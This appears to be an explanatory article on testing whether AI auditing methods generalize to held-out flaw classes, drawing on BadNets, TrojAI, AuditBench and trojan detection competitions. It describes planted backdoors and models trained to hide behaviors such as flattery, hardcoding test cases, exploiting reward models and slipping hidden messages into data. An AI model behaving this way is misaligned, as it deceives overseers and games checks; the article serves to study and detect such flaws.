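# Held-out flaw classes for testing whether AI auditing methods generalize

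## Hidden flaws in AI models and the methods that search for them

An AI audit examines a trained model for behavior that its developers or users do not want and that ordinary tests do not reveal. There are several families of auditing methods, and researchers usually test them on models in which they have planted a flaw. Most of the vocabulary comes from two such flaws, one in an image classifier and one in a language model.

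In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to sort photographs of US road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To plant a flaw, they added copies of some photographs to the training set, each with a wrong label and a yellow square the size of a Post-it note pasted onto the sign. The network labeled 86.4% of ordinary signs correctly, compared with 90.0% for a network without the flaw, but only 1.3% of signs with the yellow square. In another version, which used a single wrong label, the network labeled stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

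The language model comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviors. It answers most questions normally but subtly favors Russia's geopolitical interests in conversations about policy. The researchers trained some copies of the model on chat transcripts in which an assistant displayed this preference, and others on 40,000 invented documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had displayed it. The AuditBench models often disclosed their behaviors when asked directly, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore trained them again on answers from which another language model had removed the disclosures, and the models then rarely disclosed their behaviors.

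Both are planted flaws, which are defects that researchers put into a model so that they know the right answer when they score an audit. The target model is the model under audit, whether or not it has a planted flaw. The hidden behavior is what the flaw makes the model do, such as mislabeling a sign or favoring Russia. The trigger is the input feature or situation that sets off the behavior, such as the yellow square for the sign classifier or a discussion of policy for the language model. Some flaws have no trigger. For example, another model in the same collection flatters the user all the time. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behavior that appears only when its trigger is present, and the sign classifier is the standard example.

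The insertion method is the procedure that put the flaw into the model. Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data, while Sheshadri and colleagues used transcripts in some models and synthetic documents in others. Another method is to edit a model's weights, the numbers that training normally sets. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an editing technique that needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. It is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research program that built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, to test detection methods.

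### Why researchers plant flaws

The usual check on a new model measures its accuracy on data it has not seen. This check misses a backdoor because the buyer's test images do not contain the trigger, so an auditor has to search for the flaw. If the auditor finds nothing in a commercial model, the model may be clean or the method may be too weak, and nobody can tell which. A positive finding is also ambiguous, because a patch that makes a classifier make errors may be a planted trigger or may expose a weakness in a badly trained network.

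Finding out what training did to a model is difficult, and a method for doing so is hard to evaluate when the correct answer is unknown. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call this the ground-truth problem. They get around it by writing down a behavior first and then training a model to show it, which is fairly easy. The written description serves as the answer key.

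*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) applies the same reasoning in a blind exercise. One team invented 52 errors in a reward model, the program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and trained a language model to exploit them. One error was a high score for any recipe that includes chocolate, even if chocolate doesn't suit the dish. The team also trained the model not to admit why it behaved as it did. Four other teams, who did not know how the model had been trained, investigated it and wrote reports. Because the first team knew the model's objective, it could grade each report on whether the report named the cause of the model's behavior and listed the 52 errors.

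An answer key of this kind covers only the flaws the researchers put in. The models they start from already have quirks, and as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, an auditor may find one of those instead. That finding would be correct but still count as a miss. The researchers must also confirm that each model has the flaw they tried to give it, or they will penalize methods for missing a flaw that isn't there. To check this, Sheshadri and colleagues ran every model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behavior and had a language model score the responses.

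### How the main methods work

Weight analysis looks for traces of a flaw in a model's weights, without running the model on any input. The auditor computes summary numbers for each layer, such as the mean, the largest value or the singular values of the weight matrix (which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions). A standard statistical classifier, trained on models already known to be flawed or not, then learns which combinations of these numbers are associated with flaws. The method is quick, but it can only suggest that a model is flawed, not show what the flaw does. Reese and colleagues list this as a weakness, since an auditor who cannot name the trigger or the behavior has little proof.

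Trigger inversion tries to produce the trigger. The auditor takes a batch of clean images, picks a label, and has an optimizer adjust a patch until it makes the model assign that label to every image. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as finding the smallest trigger that flips all the inputs. The auditor then repeats the search for the other labels. A backdoor is a shortcut to one label, so a label that needs a far smaller patch than the rest is suspect. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) presents an early method of this type and gives the example of a backdoored face-recognition model that identifies anybody as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. Text is harder to search because an optimizer can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel's brightness. One TrojAI team got around this by replacing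 the unknown word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the optimizer can shift by small amounts.

A meta-classifier is a classifier whose inputs are other models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained many small "shadow models" for the same task as the target model, some clean and some with trojans. They sent each shadow model the same short list of queries, concatenated its outputs into one vector, and trained the meta-classifier to distinguish the vectors of clean models from those of models with trojans. They started with random queries and tuned them along with the classifier to make the outputs as informative as possible. An auditor can then test a new model by sending it the tuned queries and feeding its outputs to the meta-classifier, without seeing the model's weights. Whoever builds the meta-classifier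 must decide which trojans to put in the shadow models without knowing what an attacker would choose, so Xu and colleagues drew them at random from a broad range of settings.

Auditors can also question a language model, and an investigator agent is a second language model that does this with a set of tools, then tries to identify the target's hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues built an agent that can write the target's standing instructions and exchange messages with it over several turns. They add one further tool at a time to see whether it helps. For example, one tool forces the target to begin its reply with words the agent chooses, and another gives the agent a readout of the target's internal activity. After generating 25,000 tokens (word fragments), the agent must submit ten guesses, and a separate model checks whether any of them matches the planted behavior. The researchers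 repeat the investigation 16 times for each target and each set of tools.

Another approach is to make the target describe its own training. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned thousands of copies of one base model, each with a different known behavior. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any of these copies correctly answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new copy whose training is unknown and ask it the same question. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the technique to larger models and a wider range of behaviors. The target must be fine-tuned from the same base model as the copies used to train the adapter, so each new base model needs its own collection of flawed copies.

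Anomaly detectors need no examples of flaws, because they are built from normal cases only and flag whatever departs from them. Xu and colleagues describe a version of their meta-classifier that learns from clean shadow models alone and classifies any model unlike them as a trojan. A TrojAI team applied the idea inside a single model. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one label, the final layer must accept a much wider range of features for that label than for the others, which produces large positive weights in that label's row. The team summed the weights in each row and used a standard test for a single outlier. Other anomaly detectors examine one input at a time while the model is in use. STRIP, for example, lays the incoming image over other images and checks whether the predictions change. They vary for an ordinary image, but a trigger tends to override everything else in the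 mixture and keep them the same.

### Scores, false alarms and the ordinary test

Most of these methods, except for investigator agents and adapters, produce a detector, which is a program that scores how likely a model or a model's input is to be flawed. The auditor sets a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more flawed cases but also raises the false positive rate, which is the share of clean cases that the detector flags.

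The AUC (area under the curve) measures a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random flawed case above a random clean one:

AUC = P(score of flawed case > score of clean case), with ties counted as half.

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two flawed models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models score 0.5 and 0.1. The flawed model scores higher in three of the four possible flawed-clean pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.45, the detector catches one of the two flawed models and flags one of the two clean ones, a false positive rate of 50%.

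TrojAI's first rounds used cross-entropy, which treats the score as a probability and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A score of 0.9 for a clean model adds a penalty of 2.3, and a score of 0.999 adds 6.9. The early detectors often classified models correctly at a threshold of 0.5 but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and the teams spent much of their time adjusting them. The program later made AUC its main measure because it depends only on the order of the scores.

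A detector with a good AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. If 10 models in a library of 1,000 have a flaw and the false positive rate is 5%, the detector will flag about 50 clean models that the auditor then has to clear. The number of false alarms also depends on which clean models are in the test. According to Reese and colleagues, false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, because a poorly trained network that keeps confusing two categories looks much like one with a trojan. The test team therefore tried to make its models as accurate as possible, so that detectors would have to find trojans rather than poorly trained models.

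Investigator agents produce guesses instead of scores, and researchers usually measure the share of investigations in which a guess was right, which is a different quantity from AUC. Every model in the AuditBench collection has a planted behavior, so an agent's success rate there doesn't measure how often it would report a planted behavior in a clean model.

Researchers divide their models into a training set, which they use to build the method, and a test set, which they hold back to score it. In its first image round, TrojAI published 1,000 models for the competing teams to work with and kept a test set of 100 others on its own servers. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 flawed models, each with a different favorite topic that surfaces only when the user's message begins with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100.

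A split like this can detect memorization, because an adapter that had only memorized the 4,660 training topics would fail on the 100 new ones. But every model in both sets has the same kind of flaw, a favorite topic triggered by a numerical code, inserted by the same procedure. A high test score would therefore not show whether the adapter could expose a different kind of flaw, such as flattering users or inserting errors into their code.

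## What a flaw class is and what it means to hold one out

Planted flaws can differ in what the model does, in what sets the behavior off and in how researchers put it there. One can therefore write a flaw as a triple:

flaw = (behavior, trigger, insertion method)

The backdoor in the road-sign classifier is (labels stop signs as speed-limit signs, yellow square, poisoned training data). The flaw in one of the models that favor Russia is (favors Russia's interests, discussion of policy, synthetic documents). The model that flatters all the time has no trigger, so its second entry is "none". A flaw class consists of all flaws that share one or more of these entries, such as all flaws triggered by a patch, or all cases of flattery that researchers inserted with chat transcripts.

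Each entry can take many values, and the TrojAI models cover a good part of the range. The image triggers that Reese and colleagues describe include colored polygons and filters that recolor the whole picture, for example in sepia. Some polygons worked only on one kind of object, only in one part of the picture or only in one color. In models that locate objects in a scene, the triggered behaviors included deleting the box around an object, moving it and adding a box where there was nothing. Some language models responded to a trigger phrase by answering the user's question correctly and then advertising a fictional product. The insertion methods included poisoned data, edited weights and changes to a network's architecture.

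The triple leaves out the model that has the flaw. A method may fail on a familiar flaw in an unfamiliar kind of model, and TrojAI's teams had to do significant work to move a technique from images to text. One could add the base model as a fourth entry. AuditBench also trains its behaviors into a second, smaller base model, but its main results come from a single base model.

### Four kinds of hold-out

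Tests differ in how much of a triple they withhold from the people who build an auditing method. The table shows four possibilities for a team developing a backdoor detector.

| What is new in the test | Development flaws | Test flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The instance only | Mislabeling, polygon, poisoned data | Mislabeling, polygon of another shape, poisoned data |
| A value on one axis | Mislabeling, polygon, poisoned data | Mislabeling, color filter, poisoned data |
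| A combination of known values | Mislabeling, polygon, poisoned data; mislabeling, color filter, edited weights | Mislabeling, color filter, poisoned data |
| Values on several axes | Mislabeling, polygon, poisoned data | Deleted box, color filter, edited weights |

Holding out instances, as Goel and colleagues did with new favorite topics, checks only for memorization. Holding out a value on one axis is the simplest test of generalization, because if the detector fails, its builders know which change caused the failure.

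New combinations are easy to overlook. In the third row, the detector was developed on both color filters and poisoned data, but never on the two together. It may have learned to recognize filters by the marks that weight editing leaves, and would then miss a filter that came from poisoned data. Three axes with two values each give eight combinations. Two development flaws are enough to cover every value, which leaves six combinations that the detector was not developed on.

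A test with new values on several axes comes closest to encountering a flaw nobody anticipated, but a failure is hard to interpret because any of the changes could have caused it. Such a test is more useful alongside others that change one axis at a time.

In all four cases, holding something out means the builders use no example of it before the final test. This applies to choosing a method as well as training it. If a team tries three detectors on filter triggers and keeps the best, filter triggers are a development class, even if no detector was trained on them.

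### The count in AuditBench

AuditBench is a good case for working this out in numbers because Sheshadri and colleagues report which models they used to develop their tools. It combines 14 behaviors with two ways of inserting them (transcripts and synthetic documents) and two kinds of concealment training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only to imitate answers without disclosures, while Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also gives it the original disclosures as examples of what to avoid. Concealment training counts as part of the insertion method, so each behavior comes in four versions, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models in total.

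The team developed its tools on six behaviors:

- withholding information from users who might harm animals
- deferring to users who are wrong
- growing defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects
- favoring Russia in discussions of policy
- expressing skepticism about laws to regulate AI
- inventing citations on AI safety

It inserted these behaviors in both ways but concealed them only with supervised fine-tuning, which makes 6 × 2 × 1 = 12 development models.

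The other eight behaviors are flattery, self-promotion, encouraging emotional attachment, giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, becoming peppier as a conversation goes on, faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, writing reward functions that a model could exploit, and hiding messages about AI welfare in what the model takes to be synthetic data.

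| Behavior | Concealment training | Models | New relative to development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 development behaviors | Supervised fine-tuning | 12 | Nothing |
| 6 development behaviors | KTO | 12 | Concealment training |
| 8 other behaviors | Supervised fine-tuning | 16 | Behavior |
| 8 other behaviors | KTO | 16 | Both |

The researchers used the 12 development models mainly to set parameters. For example, one tool adds a vector to the target's internal activity to push it toward honest answers. The researchers tried nine strengths for this vector and kept the one that brought out the most evidence while the answers still made sense. They also chose thresholds for filtering readouts of internal activity, and discarded a group of vectors for adopting personas, such as a pirate, because those vectors did worse on these models. Running the full investigator agent for every decision would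 have cost too much, so a language model judged whether each tool's output pointed to the hidden behavior.

The split does not cover every kind of hold-out. It holds out no insertion method, because both transcripts and synthetic documents appear in development. It also has no new combinations of known values, because every held-out model has a new behavior, new concealment training or both. Triggers do not vary independently of behaviors, because each behavior has its own. If a tool misses the praise for Anthropic researchers, the cause may be the unfamiliar behavior or the unfamiliar trigger, a user who works at a particular company.

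A class can also differ from the development models in unintended ways. In the first version of the KTO models, an average of 11.2% of training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been, because of a data error. The models learned to continue past their own answers and write the user's reply. The team found such replies in 20.3% of the transcripts it sampled, almost all from KTO models. It then corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Without this check, a tool could have done better or worse on the held-out training for a reason unrelated to concealment.

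The headline averages include the 12 development models. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the success rates in their summary as averages across all models, and their detailed counts agree. The results for deferring to users cover 64 investigations, 16 for each of the four models with that behavior, and two of those four are development models.

We can calculate how much this could matter. The best tool has a second language model write many text openings for the target to continue. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of investigations with this tool and 35.5% when it could only chat. Suppose the tool succeeded every time on the 12 development models and the chat-only agent never did. The tool would still be ahead on the other 44 models, averaging 46.5% to the chat-only agent's 45.2%. The true gap on those 44 must be wider, because the chat-only agent found the animal-welfare behavior, one of the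 six used in development, in 60 of 64 investigations. The same calculation can't show whether the next two tools, which averaged 53.2% and 51.6% overall, are also ahead on the 44 models. That would require their averages on those models alone.

### Secret flaws of a familiar type

A flaw can be secret without belonging to a held-out class. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun et al., 2024) reports on a contest built around 16 backdoors in one image classifier. Twelve were already public, described in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). Of these, four had a small patch as their trigger, four had a visual style such as wood grain, and four had a natural object in the photograph (a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut). The organizers kept the triggers of the other four backdoors secret and invited entrants to discover them by any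 means. Those triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, which belong to the same natural-object class as four of the public ones.

All four secret triggers are natural objects, and each makes the classifier assign one particular wrong label to any kind of picture, just as the public fork and apple triggers do. Both the behavior and the trigger type were familiar, so the contest held out four instances but no flaw class. Five entries made 20 guesses, 15 of them correct, and two entries identified all four objects. The spoon was the only object that all five entries identified. It also most resembles a public trigger, the fork, but four objects are too few to show that the resemblance helped.

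But the public backdoors with style triggers remained hard to find. Casper and colleagues conclude that existing tools can help people find patches and natural objects, while styles "remain elusive". Whether a flaw is secret therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to find, and a high score on secret flaws from an easy class is weak evidence about other classes. If the organizers had published the patches and natural objects and kept the styles secret, the same 16 backdoors would have tested methods on a new trigger type.

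### Hold-outs in the target's own training

Some studies hold flaws out from the target model's training, which answers a different question. Anthropic did this with the model it trained to exploit errors in a reward model, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained a model on documents that described 52 errors. In the next stage, which covered 51 of those errors, they trained the model to prefer answers that exploited 46 and held out the other five by removing every training example in which their classifiers judged that one of the five could apply.

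The researchers then tested the model on questions that gave it an obvious chance to exploit an error. Training on the 46 errors also made it exploit the five held-out ones more often. Another copy, which was trained only to imitate high-scoring answers, exploited the held-out errors less often than it had before this training. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out error could have been exploited but wasn't, and that the copy learned from these not to exploit such errors.

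The test was meant to show whether the model had learned a general aim of pleasing the reward model or just 46 separate habits. No auditing method had been tuned on the 46 errors, so the result does not show whether an auditing method generalizes, but it does affect how flaws should be counted. If the model also exploits errors it never practiced, the 51 errors are better seen as occasions for one behavior than as 51 behaviors. A benchmark that used 46 of them as development classes and five as held-out classes would then be splitting a single flaw between the two sets.

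### How coarse a class should be

Whoever builds a test decides where one class ends and the next begins, and this can determine whether a flaw counts as new. The UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning* describes an early example, a 1999 contest in detecting attacks on a computer network. The training data contained 24 types of attack, and the test data added 14 more. All of them fell into four broad categories, such as probing a network for weaknesses. The contest therefore held out 14 classes if each type counts as a class, but none if each category does. Some experts believed that most novel attacks were variants of known ones, with signatures similar enough for a detector to catch. If so, the 14 new types were closer to new instances of known classes than to new classes.

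Researchers who test language models on unfamiliar tasks also have to decide what counts as unfamiliar. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) sorts datasets into clusters of similar tasks and counts a dataset as unseen only if the model has trained on nothing from any cluster containing that dataset. This rule is stricter than that of some earlier work, which the paper notes counted a task as unseen if the dataset was new. The paper also removes closely related tasks from training. For example, it drops the paraphrase data before testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. *InstructBLIP* (2023) tests models that handle both images and text on new datasets for familiar tasks and, as a higher grade of novelty, on tasks absent from training, such as answering questions about videos.

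The stricter rule would change the count in AuditBench. Flattery and uncritical praise for Anthropic researchers could both go in the same cluster as deferring to users who are wrong, which is a development behavior. Becoming peppier over a conversation resembles growing defensive about objects because both build up over several turns. But no development behavior involves writing code, so the faked programming solutions and the exploitable reward functions would be new under either rule. Success on those two would be better evidence of generalization than success on flattery.

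Research on open-set recognition has a measure that at least makes such counts explicit. In open-set recognition, a classifier must cope with categories that were absent from its training data, which Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, describe as "classes, not just instances". They define the openness of a problem as

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)),

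where the target classes are those the system has to identify. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, point out that this can go below zero. With 10 training classes, 15 testing classes and 3 target classes, it gives −0.05. They replace the number of target classes with the number of training classes:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (training classes + testing classes)).

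The testing classes include the familiar ones. The result is 0 if the test contains no new classes and approaches 1 as the number of new classes grows. For auditing, the development classes take the place of the training classes.

| Test | What counts as a class | Development classes | Testing classes | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | Behavior | 6 | 14 | 0.23 |
| AuditBench | Behavior with its full training recipe | 12 | 56 | 0.41 |
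| AuditBench | Transcripts or synthetic documents | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| SaTML competition | Individual trigger | 12 | 16 | 0.07 |
| SaTML competition | Trigger type | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The same test can therefore be fairly open or completely closed, so a single openness figure means little unless the builders state what they counted. The measure also treats all classes as equally different. If AuditBench replaced its exploitable reward functions with a second kind of flattery, its openness would stay the same, but methods that suit the development behaviors would pass the test more easily.

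### New to one method and familiar to another

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, define novelty by distance instead of by counting. In their framework, a situation x is novel if it is sufficiently unlike everything in past experience E:

min D(e, x) > δ, taken over all e in E.

D measures how dissimilar two situations are for the task in question, and δ is a threshold that someone has to choose. In auditing, E is the set of development flaws and x is the test flaw. A flaw can therefore be more or less new, and whether it belongs to a "new class" depends on the chosen threshold.

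The choice of D matters just as much, because a large change in the world may make no difference to the task. Boult and colleagues show this with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They built a controller for one set of conditions and tested it under others. Reasonable changes in gravity or pole length did not affect its performance, but a constant sideways force did.

Auditing methods also differ in what they are sensitive to. Many trigger-inversion methods assume the trigger is a compact patch, and Reese and colleagues note that a filter over the whole image challenges that assumption. For a classifier that uses weight statistics, a filter is new only if it leaves different traces in the weights. Triggers that look alike can also differ in whether a method finds them. Suppose a polygon changes the label of stop signs but not of other signs. It looks like any other polygon trigger,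 but a search for one patch that changes the label of every image may not find it. Sorting triggers by appearance would put this flaw in a development class, even though it is new for that method.

The insertion method may affect an investigator agent's success even if the agent only converses with its target and cannot observe how the model was trained. AuditBench's agents succeeded more often on models trained on synthetic documents than on those trained on transcripts. It is therefore risky to decide in advance which axes a method can ignore.

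How new a class is also depends on what the builders know about it apart from examples. Geng and colleagues call a class "unknown known" if a system has a description of it but no examples, and "unknown unknown" if the system has no information about it. Entrants to the SaTML competition had no examples of the secret triggers, but they knew which wrong label each one produced and could study four public backdoors of the same type. The AuditBench team had written descriptions of all 14 behaviors, including the eight it did not use for development. Those eight are therefore closer to "unknown known" than to "unknown unknown", the category for flaws that nobody has thought of.

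Comparing methods is difficult if novelty depends on each method's history. In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) argue that two agents cannot be compared on the "same" novelty unless they have had the same experiences. They instead define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has encountered. This definition makes comparisons possible but doesn't show how well prepared a particular agent is.

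A test of auditing methods needs both kinds of information. The benchmark's builders can state the triple for every flaw, which is the same for everyone, and each method's builders can list the flaws they used in development. These lists will differ between teams because the AuditBench models are public. The 16 models that are new in both behavior and concealment training are held out for the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues built, but they are development models for anyone who tunes a tool on all 56.

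## Keeping a flaw class unseen until the final test

To hold out an instance, a test's organizers need to hide only which models are flawed and what their particular triggers are. They can publish everything else, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran TrojAI's tests, did in the program's first round. For *image-classification-jun2020*, NIST told entrants that each trigger would be a single-colored polygon with at most 12 sides on the traffic sign, and roughly how much of the sign it would cover. This did not spoil the test, because a detector still had to work out which of 100 new models had such a trigger.

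The same description would spoil a test on a held-out class. A builder who learns that some triggers will be color filters can make a training set by applying filters to images, changing the labels and training as many flawed models as needed. It is also better to hide that the test contains a new class. Builders who expect one can prepare for each likely candidate, and if there are few plausible trigger types, one of their guesses will probably be right.

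Developers can also learn about an unseen flaw class from their test scores. Suppose a test has 50 flawed models, 10 of them with an unannounced type of trigger, and a detector catches the other 40 but none of these 10. Its developers can infer from the score of 40 out of 50 that they are missing something, and they can submit new versions until the score rises. By then they have developed the detector on that class without seeing an example of it.

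### TrojAI's procedure

In each round, TrojAI's teams built detectors on the published, labeled training models, then submitted the detectors instead of a list of predictions. As Reese and colleagues describe, a team packed its detector into a container, a single file with all the software it needs to run, and uploaded it. A NIST server fetched the container, ran it in a virtual machine with no network connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. In NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022*, a round on language tasks, the container had 15 minutes for each model.

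Sending the test models to the teams would have been simpler, but people could then have inspected them and solved the task by hand. NIST also removed files that would have revealed the answers. In its *cyber-git-dec2024* round, on models that estimate code quality, each model's folder has a file stating whether the model is poisoned, and the folders of poisoned models may also contain the trigger. The server did return logs to the teams. Organizers testing a held-out class would have to screen these logs, because a container could write a summary of every hidden model into its log.

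Teams could submit about every 12 hours, which allows 60 submissions in a month. Suppose a team submits 60 detectors that are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. On a test of 100 models, luck alone will raise the best score to about 89%. TrojAI therefore kept a third set of models, the holdout set, to measure how much teams had overfit the test set through repeated submissions.

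NIST used it after the first round on the five containers that had met the round's target, a cross-entropy below 0.3465. (A detector that output 0.5 for every model would score 0.693, twice the target.) According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), three containers met the target again, with scores of 0.22, 0.23 and 0.28, and two missed it, with 0.40 and 0.41. NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively overfit the test set. But the three successes came from only two teams, and the margins of error were about 0.1, so both failures and one of the successes could be due to chance.

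Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Because of a software bug, two of the 100 test models in that round were labeled "poisoned" but contained no trigger, and nobody outside NIST could have checked this while the set was secret.

The test team made one pool of models for each round and split it into training, test and holdout sets. The holdout set could therefore reveal overfitting, but not whether a detector would recognize an unfamiliar type of trigger. TrojAI tested that separately with "zero-day" triggers, named after security flaws that defenders have had no time to prepare for.

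NIST's documentation of individual rounds fits this account. NIST describes the test models in the language and code-quality rounds as coming from an "identical generating distribution". The language round had 210 training models and 17 trigger configurations, so if half the models had trojans, teams had about six examples of each configuration. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* gives a single list of trigger types for the whole round, and the first round used only polygons as triggers. None of these four descriptions mentions a trigger type reserved for the test.

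The program did publish fewer training models over time, to encourage detectors that need little calibration. The table shows some of its 27 datasets.

| Dataset | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
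| Language tasks, January 2022 | 210 | 420 | 420 |
| Large language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | None |
| Removing trojans from large language models, October 2024 | 2 | 21 | None |

Reese and colleagues report that teams sometimes received only one clean and one poisoned model. In their list of datasets, the only training set with two models is from a round on removing trojans, and the smallest for detection has 11. One poisoned model can't illustrate many types of trigger, so a test with so few examples comes closer to testing on a held-out class. It is still not a controlled hold-out, because the test set may contain the same type of trigger and the teams had thousands of published models from earlier rounds. The three datasets of large language models, which had the smallest training sets, also had no holdout set to check for overfitting.

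### A new insertion method in the Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition that saved a flaw class for its final round. In the primary round, some entrants used 1,000 labeled networks to build detectors, while others tried to make trojans that existing detectors would miss. For the final round, the organizers used a method from the second group to put trojans into half of 1,000 new networks, and the detector builders had to find the trojaned ones.

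The organizers had planned to use the first-place entry but instead used the method of team NJUST, which is second in the published results. The new trojans had the same kinds of triggers as before and changed labels in the same way, so the final round held out only the insertion method.

Entrants in the final round of the Trojan Detection Challenge received no labeled examples of the held-out flaw class. One of the organizers, mmazeika (2022), explained in the forum post *Final Round Dataset* that there was no training set because the round was meant to evaluate existing detectors and measure the effect of the change. According to the challenge's *Tracks* page, the organizers expected entrants to use their detectors "without modification".

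Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) had unlabeled examples of the new class, because they could download all 1,000 test networks about four days before the deadline. The rules allowed them to sort these networks into clusters, and to let a detector guess the labels and then train it further on its own guesses (pseudo-labeling). A detector could therefore adapt to the new class before the final submission. Each team had five submissions, and only the best one counted.

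Two teams achieved an AUC of 1.0 in the final round, and a third reached 0.997. Three well-known detectors that the organizers ran for comparison scored between 0.49 and 0.60. The best entries therefore lost almost no performance on the new insertion method, although it's unclear how much the unlabeled networks helped them. The final round's networks all classified handwritten digits, while the primary round also included harder image tasks, so scores from the two rounds are not directly comparable. The entrants also had some familiarity with this class of flaw, because the organizers had already made the primary round's trojans hard to detect, and one of the two teams with a perfect score had won the track for building evasive trojans.

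### How a class leaks, and what to do about it

The simplest leak occurs when builders use results on the held-out class to choose a tool or a threshold. AuditBench limited this by tuning its tools on a subset of its models. More generally, builders can avoid the leak by setting every threshold using only development classes and clean models, and by freezing the complete program before anyone runs it on the held-out class. A container makes freezing convenient because the organizers can keep the exact file they tested.

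Repeated queries are harder to control, because builders learn something from every score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, proposed releasing less information with each answer. Their algorithm computes a method's score on both the training set and the holdout set and then compares the two:

- if |training score − holdout score| is below a threshold plus random noise, return the training score
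- otherwise, return the holdout score plus random noise

In the first case, the builders receive a number they could have computed themselves, so they learn very little about the holdout set. In the second case, they learn that they have overfit, and the algorithm counts that answer against a limited budget. The builders can therefore query a holdout set many more times than usual, as long as few queries reveal overfitting.

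This works less well for a held-out class. The algorithm assumes the training and holdout sets come from the same distribution, so that a gap between their scores is a sign of overfitting. With a new class, a gap is likely even without overfitting, and the budget would soon run out. The noise also hides only small differences, so a builder who gets 0.62 instead of 0.60 for a class still learns that the detector fails on it. It is safer to allow one submission and withhold the score until development has ended.

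Using a shared base model can also expose the held-out class, because all planted flaws may change the weights in a similar way. Suppose researchers fine-tune 100 copies of a model, and the 50 flawed copies need longer training than the clean ones. A detector that subtracts the original weights could then find the flawed copies by the size of the change, whatever their behavior or trigger. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses such subtraction as one step of a detector that works well on many datasets. Reese and colleagues considered detection much easier when all models came from one source model, and they trained models from scratch whenever possible, but they could not afford to do this for large language models.

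The data pipeline can also leave detectable traces in a model. In one TrojAI round, a language model that had learned the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" completed the phrase when given only its first word. A detector that looked for such completions could work on new phrases and behaviors, but it might fail if the insertion procedure changed.

To prevent this, researchers can treat clean models the same way as flawed ones, apart from the flaw. In its language and object-detection rounds, NIST put triggers into the data of some clean models without changing the correct answers, so a detector could not rely only on signs that a model had encountered a trigger. Researchers can also use several base models and reserve one for the final test.

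In July 2022, an entrant in the Trojan Detection Challenge found a loophole in the networks that teams used to check their progress. The organizers then banned clues unrelated to what a network has learned, such as differences in the software classes of the saved networks (mmazeika, 2022, *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*). They replaced the networks within five days and deleted all previous scores. On the new set, the AUC of Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier was 9 points lower. The organizers suspected that the randomly drawn attacks happened to be harder this time. If so, chance can shift a score considerably even within familiar flaw classes.

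Hidden behaviors can also leak through an investigator agent's own training data. If a language model was trained after a benchmark was published, its training data may include the list of hidden behaviors. On AuditBench, an agent that remembered the benchmark's 14 behaviors could use its ten guesses on any ten of them without questioning the target. It would be right in 10 of 14 cases, or 71%, compared with 58% for the best tool.

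The most reliable remedy is to test on flaws whose descriptions nobody has published and keep the agent off the internet. If that is impossible, researchers can use an agent whose training data predates the benchmark. They can also ask the agent for its ten guesses before it interacts with the target. If these guesses are right more often than a sensible list of common flaws would be, the agent probably knows the benchmark.

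### When AI agents do the tuning

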